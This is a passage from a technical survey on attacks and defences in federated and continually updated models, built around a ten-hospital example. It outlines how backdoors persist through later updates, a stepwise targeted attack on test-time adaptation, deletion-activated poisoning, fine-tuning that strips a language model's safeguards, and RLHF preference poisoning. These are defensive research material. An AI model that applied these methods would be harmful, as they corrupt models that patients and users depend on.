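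Another defense is secure hardware on participants' machines. Daly and colleagues cite Intel's OpenFL, a federated system in which the server can verify what code a participant's machine ran before accepting its update. This can't show that a hospital labeled its data honestly, but a developer who supplies the training text doesn't have to rely on participants for honest data.

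## Can distributed training be private, robust and fair at once?

Nobody has yet fully achieved all three, because each goal requires a different treatment of unusual participants. A fair model must work for participants whose data differ from the average, a robust one must resist outliers, and a private one must not retain information about them. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) was an early statement of this problem.

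### Checking updates that nobody may see

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the hospitals' updates. If five hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20, the server receives −16, which doesn't reveal which hospital sent the outlier. Robust rules such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum need the separate values. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) still calls it unclear whether such rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation, which is designed for sums.

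Each hospital can partly solve this by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, to prove that its update is not too large. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that these proofs take up participants' computing time. The size limit would also stop an update of −20 but not one of −1. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the aggregator proves that it filtered the updates correctly, without revealing how many it rejected. This hides the updates from whoever checks the proof, but not necessarily from the aggregator.

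Another option is to split the work between two servers. Elsa, a system described in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026), keeps honest participants' updates private even if one server is malicious. The hospitals would have to find two operators who won't collude.

The hospitals could also run the whole robust rule inside a cryptographic protocol, so that nobody sees the inputs. Adding hidden numbers takes little computation, but finding a median requires comparing them, which takes much more. According to *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), earlier systems therefore filtered whole updates by their distances from one another instead of comparing every parameter separately.

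*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids the resource-intensive comparisons by computing the median from a series of counts. For one parameter with values between −2 and 2, the method works as follows.

1. The system announces a threshold, which is 0 at first.
2. Each participant privately compares its own value with the threshold. Its answer is 1 if the value is at or below the threshold, and 0 otherwise.
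3. It splits the answer into random-looking shares and sends them to a small committee of participants. The committee checks that the answer is 0 or 1 without learning which.
4. The committees add up all the answers, add noise and publish the total.
5. If the total is more than half the number of participants, the system lowers the threshold. Otherwise it raises it. Then it asks again.

Without the noise, only one of the five hospitals has a value at or below 0, so the median must be above 0. Four have values at or below 1, so the median can't be above 1. Testing thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 then narrows the median to between 0.875 and 1. Each lie from a malicious hospital changes a count by at most one.

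Giskard tolerates attackers as long as they make up less than a quarter of the participants. In tests with up to a million participants, the busiest one handled almost a thousand times less data than in the closest earlier system.

This approach is unsuitable for small groups because every published count uses some of the privacy budget, so publishing many counts means adding more noise to each. Suppose a small model has 10,000 parameters and trains for 50 rounds, with ten thresholds per parameter per round. At the budget of Gboard's Spanish model ($\rho = 0.81$), the noise in each count would need a standard deviation of about 1,760. That is less than 0.2 percent of a million participants but would hide a count of ten hospitals. The hospitals could leave out this noise and run DP-SGD on their own scans instead, but that creates a different problem.

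### Noise gives attackers cover

When each hospital adds noise to its update, honest updates become harder to tell from false ones. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and turns the honest updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 into 3.1, −0.6, 1.9 and −1.2. A false update of −2 would stand out among the original values but not among the noisy ones.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this cost entirely. Suppose $n$ hospitals have $m$ scans each, up to $f$ of the hospitals are corrupt, and the model has $d$ parameters. Each honest hospital protects its individual scans from the server and the other hospitals with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$. Let $G$ measure how much the honest hospitals' gradients differ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed error can't be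 smaller than

$$\frac{d}{n\,(m\varepsilon)^2} + \frac{f}{n\,(m\varepsilon)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n}$$

The error is the amount by which the model's average loss on the honest hospitals' data exceeds the lowest possible loss.

| Part of the bound | Source of the error | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| $d/(n(m\varepsilon)^2)$ | privacy alone | with an unlimited budget |
| $f/(n(m\varepsilon)^2)$ | privacy and corrupt hospitals together | with an unlimited budget or no corrupt hospitals |
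| $fG^2/n$ | corrupt hospitals alone | with no corrupt hospitals, or if honest ones have matching data |

Halving the privacy budget quadruples the joint cost in the middle row. The share of corrupt hospitals would have to fall by three quarters to keep that cost the same.

Combining privacy with robustness adds extra error because the server can't identify the honest hospitals. Its result has to be accurate for every group of $n-f$ hospitals that might be the honest ones, so it can't rely on averaging across all hospitals to cancel the noise. It depends more on information about each individual hospital, which the privacy budget limits.

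For large models, the extra error from combining privacy with robustness can be tiny compared with the error from privacy alone. The ratio between them is $f/d$, so with two corrupt hospitals and a million parameters, the extra error is 500,000 times smaller. But this requires an aggregation rule that matches the bound. For the coordinate-wise median, the known guarantee has an additional factor of $d$ in this term, so in this example it allows an extra error twice as large as the error from privacy alone.

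For ten hospitals with 10,000 scans each, the proof's full bound applies only to budgets below about 0.018, though the joint part holds for budgets up to 1.

Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm that matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor. Each hospital clips its gradients, adds noise and sends a running average of the results, which smooths out some of the noise. For every possible group of $n-f$ hospitals, the server measures how widely the updates spread in the direction where they vary most. It then averages the updates from the group with the smallest spread.

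The match holds for losses with a single lowest point, which excludes most neural networks. The search is also very slow. With two corrupt hospitals out of ten there are 45 groups to check, but with ten out of 100 there are 17 trillion. The work per group also grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The position paper *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) reports that the researchers tested the search with only seven participants and 69 parameters. A later rule called CAF avoids checking every group, but the computation it needs still grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

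*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops the 2023 analysis's assumption that gradients never exceed a fixed size, which fails even for a simple quadratic loss. Its guarantee also covers the kinds of loss that neural networks have, but still weakens as the privacy budget shrinks or the share of corrupt participants grows. The paper tests the method only on handwritten digits.

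These results all assume that the hospitals don't trust the server. If a trusted server adds the noise after aggregation, attackers can't use it to disguise their updates. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness then reinforce each other.

### Honest hospitals with unusual patients

If an honest update of −2 from a hospital with unusual patients replaces the false update of −20, the average of the five updates is 0.4. The median is 1.0, the same as it would be without that hospital.

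A better rule can't fully solve this, as a short proof in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows. It uses a common definition of robustness, which limits how far the result $F$ may lie from the honest participants' average $\bar{x}_H$:

$$\|F - \bar{x}_H\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \text{(variance of the honest updates)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant, and the limit must hold for every group that might be the honest one. Suppose the server has to tolerate two corrupt hospitals out of ten, and eight hospitals send 0 while two send 1. The two that send 1 might be corrupt, in which case the honest updates have no variance and the result must be exactly 0. The rule must therefore return 0 even if all ten hospitals are honest and the correct average is 0.2, because it receives the same updates in both cases.

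Real updates always differ somewhat, so a robust rule can give outliers some weight. But the more attackers it has to tolerate, the more outliers from honest hospitals it may have to ignore. If the hospitals overestimate the number of attackers, they exclude updates that reflect unusual patients for no benefit, and if they underestimate it, the attackers can corrupt the model.

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which robust rules filtered out honest participants with rare data, particularly from minority groups. The server needs other evidence to tell such participants from attackers. A method called FLTrust checks updates against a small clean dataset held by the server. Nayak (2024) objects in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* that regulated institutions can't always provide one. The dataset would also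 have to include the unusual patients, or the server might still reject their hospital's update.

### Participants who make the model unfair

A malicious hospital can also attack fairness directly. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains its local model to be accurate and unfair at the same time:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell(\theta) - \lambda\, M(\theta)$$

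Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, $M$ is the disparity between groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to increasing $M$. The table shows the statistical parity difference for ten participants who trained on randomly divided census data. FairFed and FairTrade are methods designed to make federated learning fairer.

| Aggregation | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
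| Average | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 |

The attack barely reduced accuracy. The median allowed less than a third of the increase in disparity that the average did, but it can't remove existing disparity. FairFed gives less weight to participants whose fairness differs from that of the shared model. When participants have similar data, the weights are nearly equal, so FairFed did no better than the average. FairTrade, which has participants train under a fairness constraint, stayed far fairer than the others even under attack.

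Kasyap and colleagues say that their attack increases bias by up to 90 percent. They got that figure on another dataset, where bias rose from 0.001 to 0.010, by dividing the increase by the final value. Bias grew tenfold but remained very small.

The attack did more damage when the researchers divided the data by a personal attribute, so that participants held data on different kinds of people. Two attackers then raised the disparity to 0.99 with the average and 0.95 with the median. Accuracy also fell to about 50 percent, which the hospitals would notice. FairTrade kept the disparity to 0.085, but its accuracy fell from 75 to 58 percent.

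Other attacks need little cooperation or data. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) used a single malicious participant among up to 30 to make a model favour two classes at the expense of the rest. In *EAB-FL* (2024), the attacker works alone and leaves its own data unaltered, so checks on the data do not detect the attack.

A participant may make a model less fair out of self-interest, because fairness constraints can lower accuracy. *PFAttack* (2024) describes a participant who retrains the model to restore the bias that fair training had removed. The attack worked against four fair training methods and three robust aggregation rules.

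### A test with rare network attacks

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied all three goals together in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*. They trained a model to detect attacks in computer network traffic, with the data divided randomly among ten participants. Each participant used DP-SGD, and the server took the median of their updates. In some runs, 20 or 40 percent of the participants flipped their labels or sent random updates.

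The researchers measured overall performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Their fairness ratio divides the lowest detection rate among nine types of attack by the highest, so 1 means the model detects all types equally well. The table shows results without malicious participants.

| | No privacy noise | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
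| F1 score | 0.954 | 0.738 |
| Fairness ratio | 0.750 | 0.205 |

At first the damage looked far worse. With a privacy budget of 1, the F1 score was only 0.007 and the model detected almost none of the rare attacks, because the researchers had used the same learning rate for every budget. When they adjusted the rate to the budget, the F1 score rose to 0.738. Without that check, they might have concluded that strong privacy and robustness can't be combined. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the adjustment. According to the text, the learning rate should fall as noise increases, but according to a caption, it rises as the budget shrinks, which means more noise.

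The remaining fall in the fairness ratio is weak evidence because it depends on five examples of the rarest attack type, computer worms. The model detected one of the five, or 20 percent, which accounts for the ratio of 0.205. Detecting one more would have doubled the ratio to about 0.41. The ratio rose to about 0.4 in some runs where participants flipped their labels, which, taken at face value, would suggest that sabotage made the model fairer. The result for shellcode, another rare type, is more reliable because it is based on 80 examples, of which the model detected 52.5 percent at a budget of 1.

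Tory and colleagues suggest that the median suppresses honest updates about rare attacks because noise makes them look more like malicious ones. Their experiment can't test this, because they never tested noise without the median. DP-SGD also harms small groups in central training, where there is no median, and that effect alone might explain the results. The study used only one dataset, and dividing it randomly probably improved results on the rare attack types, since no single participant held most of their examples.

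Nayak made the missing comparison on synthetic data that resemble fraud or medical-risk records. Five of the 20 participants attacked by reversing and doubling their updates. With the trimmed mean, the F1 score for the less common class fell from 0.393 to 0.119 when participants added noise for privacy. With plain averaging, it was 0.030 without noise and 0.024 with it. Noise therefore removed most of the trimmed mean's benefit. This is only one simulation, and its privacy calculation assumes that each participant has a one-in-twenty chance of joining a round, although all of them join every round. The real privacy guarantee is therefore much weaker than stated.

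### Noise or encryption?

*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared adding noise with two cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, and multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from inputs that none of them sees. The tests covered 50 participants and four datasets, including brain scans and card payments. Both cryptographic methods preserved accuracy and fairness better than noise, particularly when participants had different data.

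Encryption hides training updates without changing them. But it doesn't protect the finished model, which can still reveal its training data, so it can't replace differential privacy.

The comparison may also exaggerate the harm from noise. Wasif and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings for a model without privacy protection, then used them for every method. The same mistake caused the apparent collapse in the intrusion-detection study. In some runs on the brain scans, the noise made training fail altogether.

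The two studies also define fairness differently. Wasif and colleagues measured whether the model worked equally well for each participant, while Tory and colleagues compared types of attack. Neither compared groups of people. A model could be equally accurate at all ten hospitals and still miss pneumonia more often in women than in men at each one.

### Proposals that claim all three

In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025) propose a system they describe as fair, private and robust. Participants with higher losses get more weight, each participant adds noise to its gradient, and the server discards the longest and shortest gradients. In a test with 20 participants, four of them malicious, the system reached 92.0 percent accuracy at the strongest fairness setting, compared with 75.0 percent for Krum. However, Krum's accuracy varied less between participants.

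Each of the three claims is weaker than it sounds. Fairness again means similar accuracy across participants. The paper reports how much noise it adds for privacy but gives no privacy budget for its experiments, and the method as described doesn't clip gradients, so nothing limits how much one record can change them. The length check used for robustness can't distinguish a false update of −1 from an honest update of 1, because both have the same length. It may also discard updates from an honest hospital whose unusual patients produce long gradients.

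Allouah and colleagues argue in a position paper that no system can combine strong privacy, robustness and efficiency against the worst possible attackers, so developers should say which assumptions they relax. They write that hospital collaborations typically favour privacy and efficiency over robustness. In one experiment they cite, poisoning 10 percent of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85 percent to below chance, and nobody detected the attack.

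If the ten hospitals trusted a server with secure hardware, like that in Google's newer system, they could send it their updates without adding noise. A program inside the hardware could then inspect each update, apply a robust rule and add noise only to the result. That would largely resolve the conflicts between privacy and robustness, but it wouldn't help the hospital with unusual patients, because the median would still ignore its update of −2.

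## Do defences last when a model keeps learning after release?

Every update gives attackers another chance and can weaken defences that worked when the model was released. The risk depends on how the model learns. In periodic retraining, the developer trains a new model on all the data collected so far. In continual learning, the developer trains the existing model on the new data alone, which takes much less computation. In test-time adaptation, the model adjusts to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, such as images from a hospital's new scanner.

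Suppose the ten hospitals have 100,000 scans and clinicians send in 1,000 corrections in a month, 250 of them false. If the hospitals retrain on everything, the false corrections make up about 0.25 percent of the data. If they train on the corrections alone, the share is 25 percent. The attacker can also test whether the attempt worked on the new version and try again next month. People who rate a language model's answers have a similar opportunity.

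Even without an attacker, continual learning makes a model lose old skills, because training on new data moves the parameters away from the values that worked for earlier tasks. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit it by penalising changes to important parameters, by replaying stored examples of old data, or by adding new parameters for new tasks.

### One poisoned batch

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, measured how far the damage from one bad batch spreads. They divided CIFAR-10 into five pairs of categories and trained a model on one pair at a time, without storing old images. In the third pair, they applied a standard corruption, such as blur, to every image in one category and left all the labels correct. The model could then tell the two categories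 apart by the corruption instead of the objects. The table shows final accuracy in percent and includes, for comparison, a model trained on all the pairs together.

| | Together, clean | Together, poisoned | In sequence, clean | In sequence, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pairs | 93.4 | 93.8 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Poisoned pair | 93.6 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 41.9 |
| Later pairs | 92.4 | 92.7 | 63.9 | 50.2 |

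The damage stayed within the poisoned pair when the model learned everything together, but spread to categories the attacker never touched when it learned in sequence. The attacker needed no access to the model or to other batches, but had to control nearly all the images in the chosen category. In a related test, corrupting 80 percent of those images did much less harm than corrupting all of them. A supplier who provides a whole month's data could carry out this attack, and the developer might not notice, because the images set aside for checking come from the same bad batch.

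Attackers can also disrupt a model's future learning. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) labelled images of one handwritten digit as another that the model was due to learn later. The model's accuracy on the later digit was up to 62 percentage points lower than without the attack, even though that digit's own training images were clean. The model replayed stored examples, so replay alone isn't a sufficient defence. However, the attacker had to relabel a whole batch and know a category that the model would learn later. Subtler versions that slightly altered the earlier images were unreliable and sometimes raised accuracy on the later category.

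### Backdoors that outlast updates

Later training can remove a backdoor by accident. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in an image classifier, and all three stopped working after the model had learned two or three new tasks.

They then designed a backdoor to last. The attacker controls the training of one task and measures how strongly each neuron affects the loss on it. The most important neurons tend to change little in later training, so the attacker ties the trigger to them. In tests with a small square as the trigger, the backdoor usually still worked on more than 90 percent of marked images after clean training on all the later tasks, and the lowest rate was 82 percent. Replay didn't help. On the smaller of two networks, the backdoor's average success rate was about 91 percent, both with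 replay and with methods that penalise parameter changes.

This attacker is stronger than a dishonest labeller because the attack changes the training procedure and the parameters directly. A hospital that builds on a downloaded model faces that risk. But the result may not fully apply to monthly updates on pneumonia. In one measurement, different tasks shared at most 6.4 percent of their important neurons, which helps explain why training on later tasks did not disturb the backdoor. Updates on the same task would probably disturb it more.

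### Models that adapt to their inputs

Test-time adaptation lets one user's inputs affect another user's results. Many methods adjust scores using the average of the current batch. Suppose a model flags a scan if its score is at least 1 above that average. A patient's scan scores 3, and the four other scans in the batch score 1 each. The average is 1.4, so the model flags the patient's scan. If an attacker adds five scans that score 4 each, the average rises to 2.7 and the model no longer flags it.

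Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, turned this into a targeted attack that works as follows.

1. The attacker obtains a copy of the original model and collects some images.
2. The attacker puts a trigger on some of these images, which stand in for the victims' images, and makes small changes to others.
3. The attacker adjusts the small changes until the model gives the marked images a chosen label whenever it processes them all together. Answers for the remaining images should stay normal.
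4. The attacker submits the altered images to the real service, in the same batch as victims' images that carry the trigger.

In tests of five adaptation methods on degraded CIFAR-10 images, the attacked models gave 79 to 96 percent of marked images the attacker's label, compared with about 3 percent without an attack. The overall mix of predicted labels barely changed, so monitoring it would reveal little.

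Existing defences did poorly. Some adaptation methods skip inputs the model is unsure about, but the model was more confident about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones. With the median of each batch used instead of the average, the attack still succeeded about 80 percent of the time. Averaging the parameters over many updates cut the success rate to about 13 percent. It rose to 41 percent when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the submitted images, without optimising the attack against this defence.

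The attack fails if the attacker can't get images into the victim's batch. A hospital that adapts its own copy of the model, using only its own scans, is therefore much safer than one that shares an adapting service with strangers.

### Robustness wears off

Fine-tuning can easily undo adversarial training. *BIRD* (2025) notes that robust image models often lose their robustness when developers fine-tune them on new data. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on unaltered images without training the model to keep resisting altered ones. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning on six datasets and found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Updating only a few peripheral parameters gave the best balance on simple tasks, while harder tasks needed changes to more central layers.

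Adversarial training during the update helps only if it covers the old attacks too. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) started with a model trained to resist small changes to pixel values and fine-tuned it against an attack that moves pixels slightly. Training on the new attack alone usually made such models quickly lose their resistance to the old one. When each step used whichever attack did more damage, the model withstood both attacks on 41.6 percent of images, compared with 28.0 to 40.8 percent for models trained from scratch against both. The hospitals could therefore keep their model robust without retraining it from scratch, but every monthly update would need a PGD search.

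A model can become more robust without forgetting more of what it learned earlier. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) uses adversarial changes to smooth the model and bring its representations of different tasks closer together. In most of its tests, this improved robustness and kept ordinary accuracy about the same or raised it.

Safeguards in language models also weaken with further training. In *MetaDefense* (2025), an attacker fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, to comply with harmful requests. Against five earlier defences, the attack succeeded 54 to 65 percent of the time after 20 passes over the data. After 100 passes it succeeded 69 to 75 percent of the time, about as often as against an undefended model (74 percent). The paper's own defence, which acts before and while the model writes an answer, held the rate to 2.4 percent. The defence's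 developers ran these tests, on one model and one dataset.

### Privacy budgets add up

Suppose the hospitals run DP-SGD every month on the same records, with a budget of 0.5 each time. One patient's record can then multiply the probability of any single month's outcome by at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. An attacker who sees all twelve versions can combine the evidence, so the factors multiply:

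$$\left(e^{0.5}\right)^{12} = e^{6} \approx 403$$

The total budget for the year is 6. An attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that a patient is in the data could become at most 62 percent sure after one update, and at most 99.8 percent sure after twelve. The $\delta$ values also add up.

The simple sum is pessimistic because it assumes that the noise favours the attacker as much as possible every month. Random noise rarely does that twelve times in a row, and better accounting allows for this. On the $\rho$ scale that Google uses for Gboard, with a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, a monthly $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 is a $\rho$ of about 0.0053. Twelve updates add up to 0.064, which converts back to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.8. After four years the total $\varepsilon$ would be about 3.7, compared with 24 from the simple sum.

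Under the conditions set out in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues, 2024), using fresh data for each update helps even more. If each patient's data appear in only one update, the total privacy loss stays at 0.5 however many updates follow, because later updates start from a model that is already private and further processing can't weaken its guarantee.

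Each time the hospitals replay a stored scan, meaning they train the model on it again, they use up more of that patient's privacy budget. The stored scans are also private records that someone could steal. Replaying public scans instead avoids both problems.

Tobaben and colleagues also describe a leak that adding noise to the parameters can't prevent. Suppose one patient has a rare form of pneumonia and the next version of the model includes that disease as a new label. Anyone who knows the patient's diagnosis can tell from the list of labels that the scan was in the data. To prevent this, the hospitals can set the list in advance from a public source or use part of the privacy budget to choose the labels.

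Privacy accounting also has to suit data that arrive over time. Adding one record to a stream can push later records into different batches, so that one record may change many model updates. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (2026) warns that simple analyses of repeated releases don't directly apply in such cases.

### Comparing two versions

Adding more data normally makes each record harder to detect, but not if the attacker has the previous version of the model. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of its patients after every ten admissions. After 40 patients the average is 60, and after 50 it is 61. The sum of the ages has risen from 2,400 to 3,050, so the ten new patients have an average age of 65. An attacker looking for one person now only has to search a group of ten instead of 50.

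Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, proved under simplifying assumptions that the best attack on averages like this depends only on the versions just before and just after the record was added. This attack doesn't weaken as more data arrive. The same idea works on trained models, where the change in parameters replaces the change in the average. DP-SGD with a privacy budget of 8 made all their attacks much weaker, but comparing versions still revealed more than the final model alone. The attacks work best when the attacker knows when the record might have been added, which for a patient could be the date of a hospital visit.

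Attackers can also try to work out when a record was added to or removed from a model's training data. In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) updated small language models 80 times, adding and removing records each time. Their attacker trained a similar series of models to learn how confidence in a record changes when it is added or removed, then looked for the same patterns in the target. Confidence settled quickly after a record was added but kept fluctuating after it was removed.

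For one model, the attack found 94 percent of the versions that contained a given record, and 89 percent of the versions it named were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 91, though a cruder attack that named nearly every version scored 78. In another run, the score fell from 90 to 73 when the attacker saw half the versions, and to 48 with a quarter of them. The hospitals could therefore reduce this risk by releasing fewer versions and by withdrawing old ones before attackers save them. Fu and colleagues don't report how many people the attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, so the danger to any one patient is unclear.

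### Deletion on request

In the European Union, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, and a model trained on that data may need to change too. Removing the data's influence from the model is called machine unlearning, and Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two standards for it. Exact unlearning produces the same model as retraining without the erased data, while approximate unlearning only requires a model statistically close to that one.

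Retraining from scratch meets the exact standard but takes the most computing. Training separate models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting defence against poisoning, takes less because only the affected models need retraining. With 50 parts, a single deletion request affects one model. Ten requests spread at random affect about nine, and 50 affect about 32, so the method saves less computing as requests build up. Accuracy also falls, as it does with voting.

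Approximate unlearning methods estimate how a record changed the model's parameters and reverse that change. According to Sosnin and colleagues, certificates based on such estimates can be inaccurate for neural networks. Differentially private training meets the approximate standard automatically because it limits each record's influence, but it often reduces performance too much. The CrossRiskEval tests showed that unlearning can also raise other risks in language models.

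Good accuracy after unlearning isn't evidence that the unlearning worked. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that a CIFAR-10 classifier remained fairly accurate even after fine-tuning on adversarial examples with wrong labels, so accuracy can miss changes inside a model. A better test is whether a membership attack can still tell the deleted record from one the model never saw.

Deleting someone's data from a model at their request can expose that person. Fu and colleagues cite several attacks that identify the removed records by comparing the model before and after unlearning. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because the two versions then differ only by the effect of the deletion. Handling many deletions and additions in one update makes a single record harder to identify.

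An attacker can also use deletion to activate poisoned data. Suppose someone contributes 250 pneumonia scans that carry a trigger and are labelled healthy, along with enough correctly labelled scans with the same trigger to cancel their effect. The model passes every test. The attacker then asks the hospitals to delete the correctly labelled scans, and unlearning them leaves a working backdoor, even when it is done correctly. Fu and colleagues exclude such attackers from their study, but the hospitals can't rule them out, so they should test the model as thoroughly after a deletion as after new training. Someone who knows how the data are divided could also send one deletion request for each of the 50 parts and force the hospitals to retrain every model.

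### Group disparities change with the patients

A model can become less fair without any update. Suppose a diagnostic model misses 10 percent of pneumonia cases on old scanners and 30 percent on a new one, for both men and women. If the new scanner is used for 10 percent of men with pneumonia and 50 percent of women with pneumonia, the model misses 12 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. The change in equipment causes the entire gap of 8 percentage points.

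Updating the model on scans from the new scanner should narrow the gap, but other defences can interfere. A month's corrections may include only a few young women, and DP-SGD tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups. A poisoning filter may also reject the new scans because they look different from earlier ones.

### Keeping the defences working

Replaying trusted data is the most broadly useful remedy. It limits forgetting and dilutes poison. It also preserves robustness if the hospitals apply adversarial attacks to the replayed scans during training. Pawlak and colleagues found that stored examples weakened their attack, but they note that their set-up guaranteed those examples were clean. The hospitals would need to choose the stored scans carefully, include every patient group, and never refill the store automatically from new corrections.

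Rollback means saving the model before each update and restoring it if the update looks harmful. Pawlak and colleagues flagged a batch as poisoned if it changed the network's internal activity more than a clean batch had. In a test where 8 percent of batches were poisoned, the method caught 60 percent of the poisoned batches and classified 86.2 percent of all batches correctly when the attack corrupted half the categories in a batch. In 100 updates, it would catch about five of the eight poisoned batches and discard about 11 clean ones. Labelling every batch clean would have been correct more often, 92 percent of the time. The method is better used to choose batches for a person to inspect than to roll back updates automatically, particularly since a clean batch from a new children's clinic might also trigger it.

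Restoring an old version also brings back the influence of data that patients have since had deleted. The hospitals therefore need to record deletions so they can repeat them after a rollback.

In a staged release, one or two hospitals try the new version first, or run it alongside the old one without acting on its answers. This can reveal forgetting and sudden losses of accuracy before they affect everyone. It is much less likely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet, and a small trial will include too few patients from some groups to measure disparities.

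The hospitals should repeat their tests for privacy, robustness and group disparity after every update. The privacy test should compare successive versions of the model, as an attacker would. They should also compare each result with the original release's result as well as the previous month's. If they accept any monthly fall in robustness of up to 2 percentage points, a model that loses 1.5 points a month will pass every time and be 18 points worse after a year.

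## How can people who label, rate or review a system be used to attack it?

Many defences rely on people to supply correct labels, rate answers or catch mistakes. An attacker can be one of these people, or can bribe or deceive them. The table shows which steps involve people in the ten-hospital case.

| Task | Who does it | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | contractors label scans | give false labels |
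| Choosing examples to label | software picks scans for the contractors | supply scans that the software will pick |
| Rating answers | doctors compare two summaries of a letter | prefer the worse one |
| Giving feedback in use | clinicians correct the model | send false corrections |
| Reviewing decisions | radiologists check the model's answers | exploit their trust in the model |

### Ten raters

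Developers often ask several people to label the same example and take the majority answer. Suppose ten clinicians label each scan, each clinician is right 80 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and a coin toss settles ties. The final label is then right for about 98 percent of scans.

Now suppose three of the ten collude to answer wrongly. The group gets a scan right if six or seven of the other clinicians do, and half the time if five do:

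$$P(\text{right}) = P(7) + P(6) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(5) = 0.210 + 0.367 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.275) \approx 0.71$$

The group's error rate rises from 2 to 29 percent. If the three raters had guessed at random, it would have been 8 percent. Honest raters also tend to make the same mistakes on hard scans, so a real group's error rates would probably be higher.

### Choosing which examples to label

Labeling takes expert time, so developers often use active learning, which selects the examples that the model classifies with the least confidence and sends them to people to label. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, points out that this helps attackers, because the model often has low confidence on poisoned examples, which makes them more likely to be selected.

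Suppose the hospitals have 100,000 unlabelled scans, 500 of them supplied by an attacker, and can afford to label 1,000. Random selection would pick about five of the attacker's scans. If the attacker has made all 500 look highly uncertain, active learning could pick every one, and they would make up half of the labelled data.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. Their backdoors worked up to 94 percent of the time with only 0.5 to 1 percent of the data poisoned, and the human annotators didn't notice. Honest labellers therefore don't protect against this attack. The 2019 review describes a defence that mixes random selection with other criteria. This lowers the attacker's share of the selected scans, but some of the scans people label then do little to improve the model.

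### How ratings train a language model

To train a language model on preferences, a developer shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. DPO, the alignment method in the CrossRiskEval tests, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices.

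If 80 percent of raters prefer answer A, the formula gives a gap of 1.39 between the two scores. If 30 percent of raters collude to choose B, only 56 percent of the ratings favour A and the gap shrinks to 0.24. If 40 percent collude, the share falls to 48 percent and the reward model learns to score B higher.

Attackers need to poison a far smaller share of the data if they concentrate on one topic or trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned preference pairs equal to 1 to 5 percent of the original data, which was enough to make a model's output mention a chosen target favorably or unfavorably.

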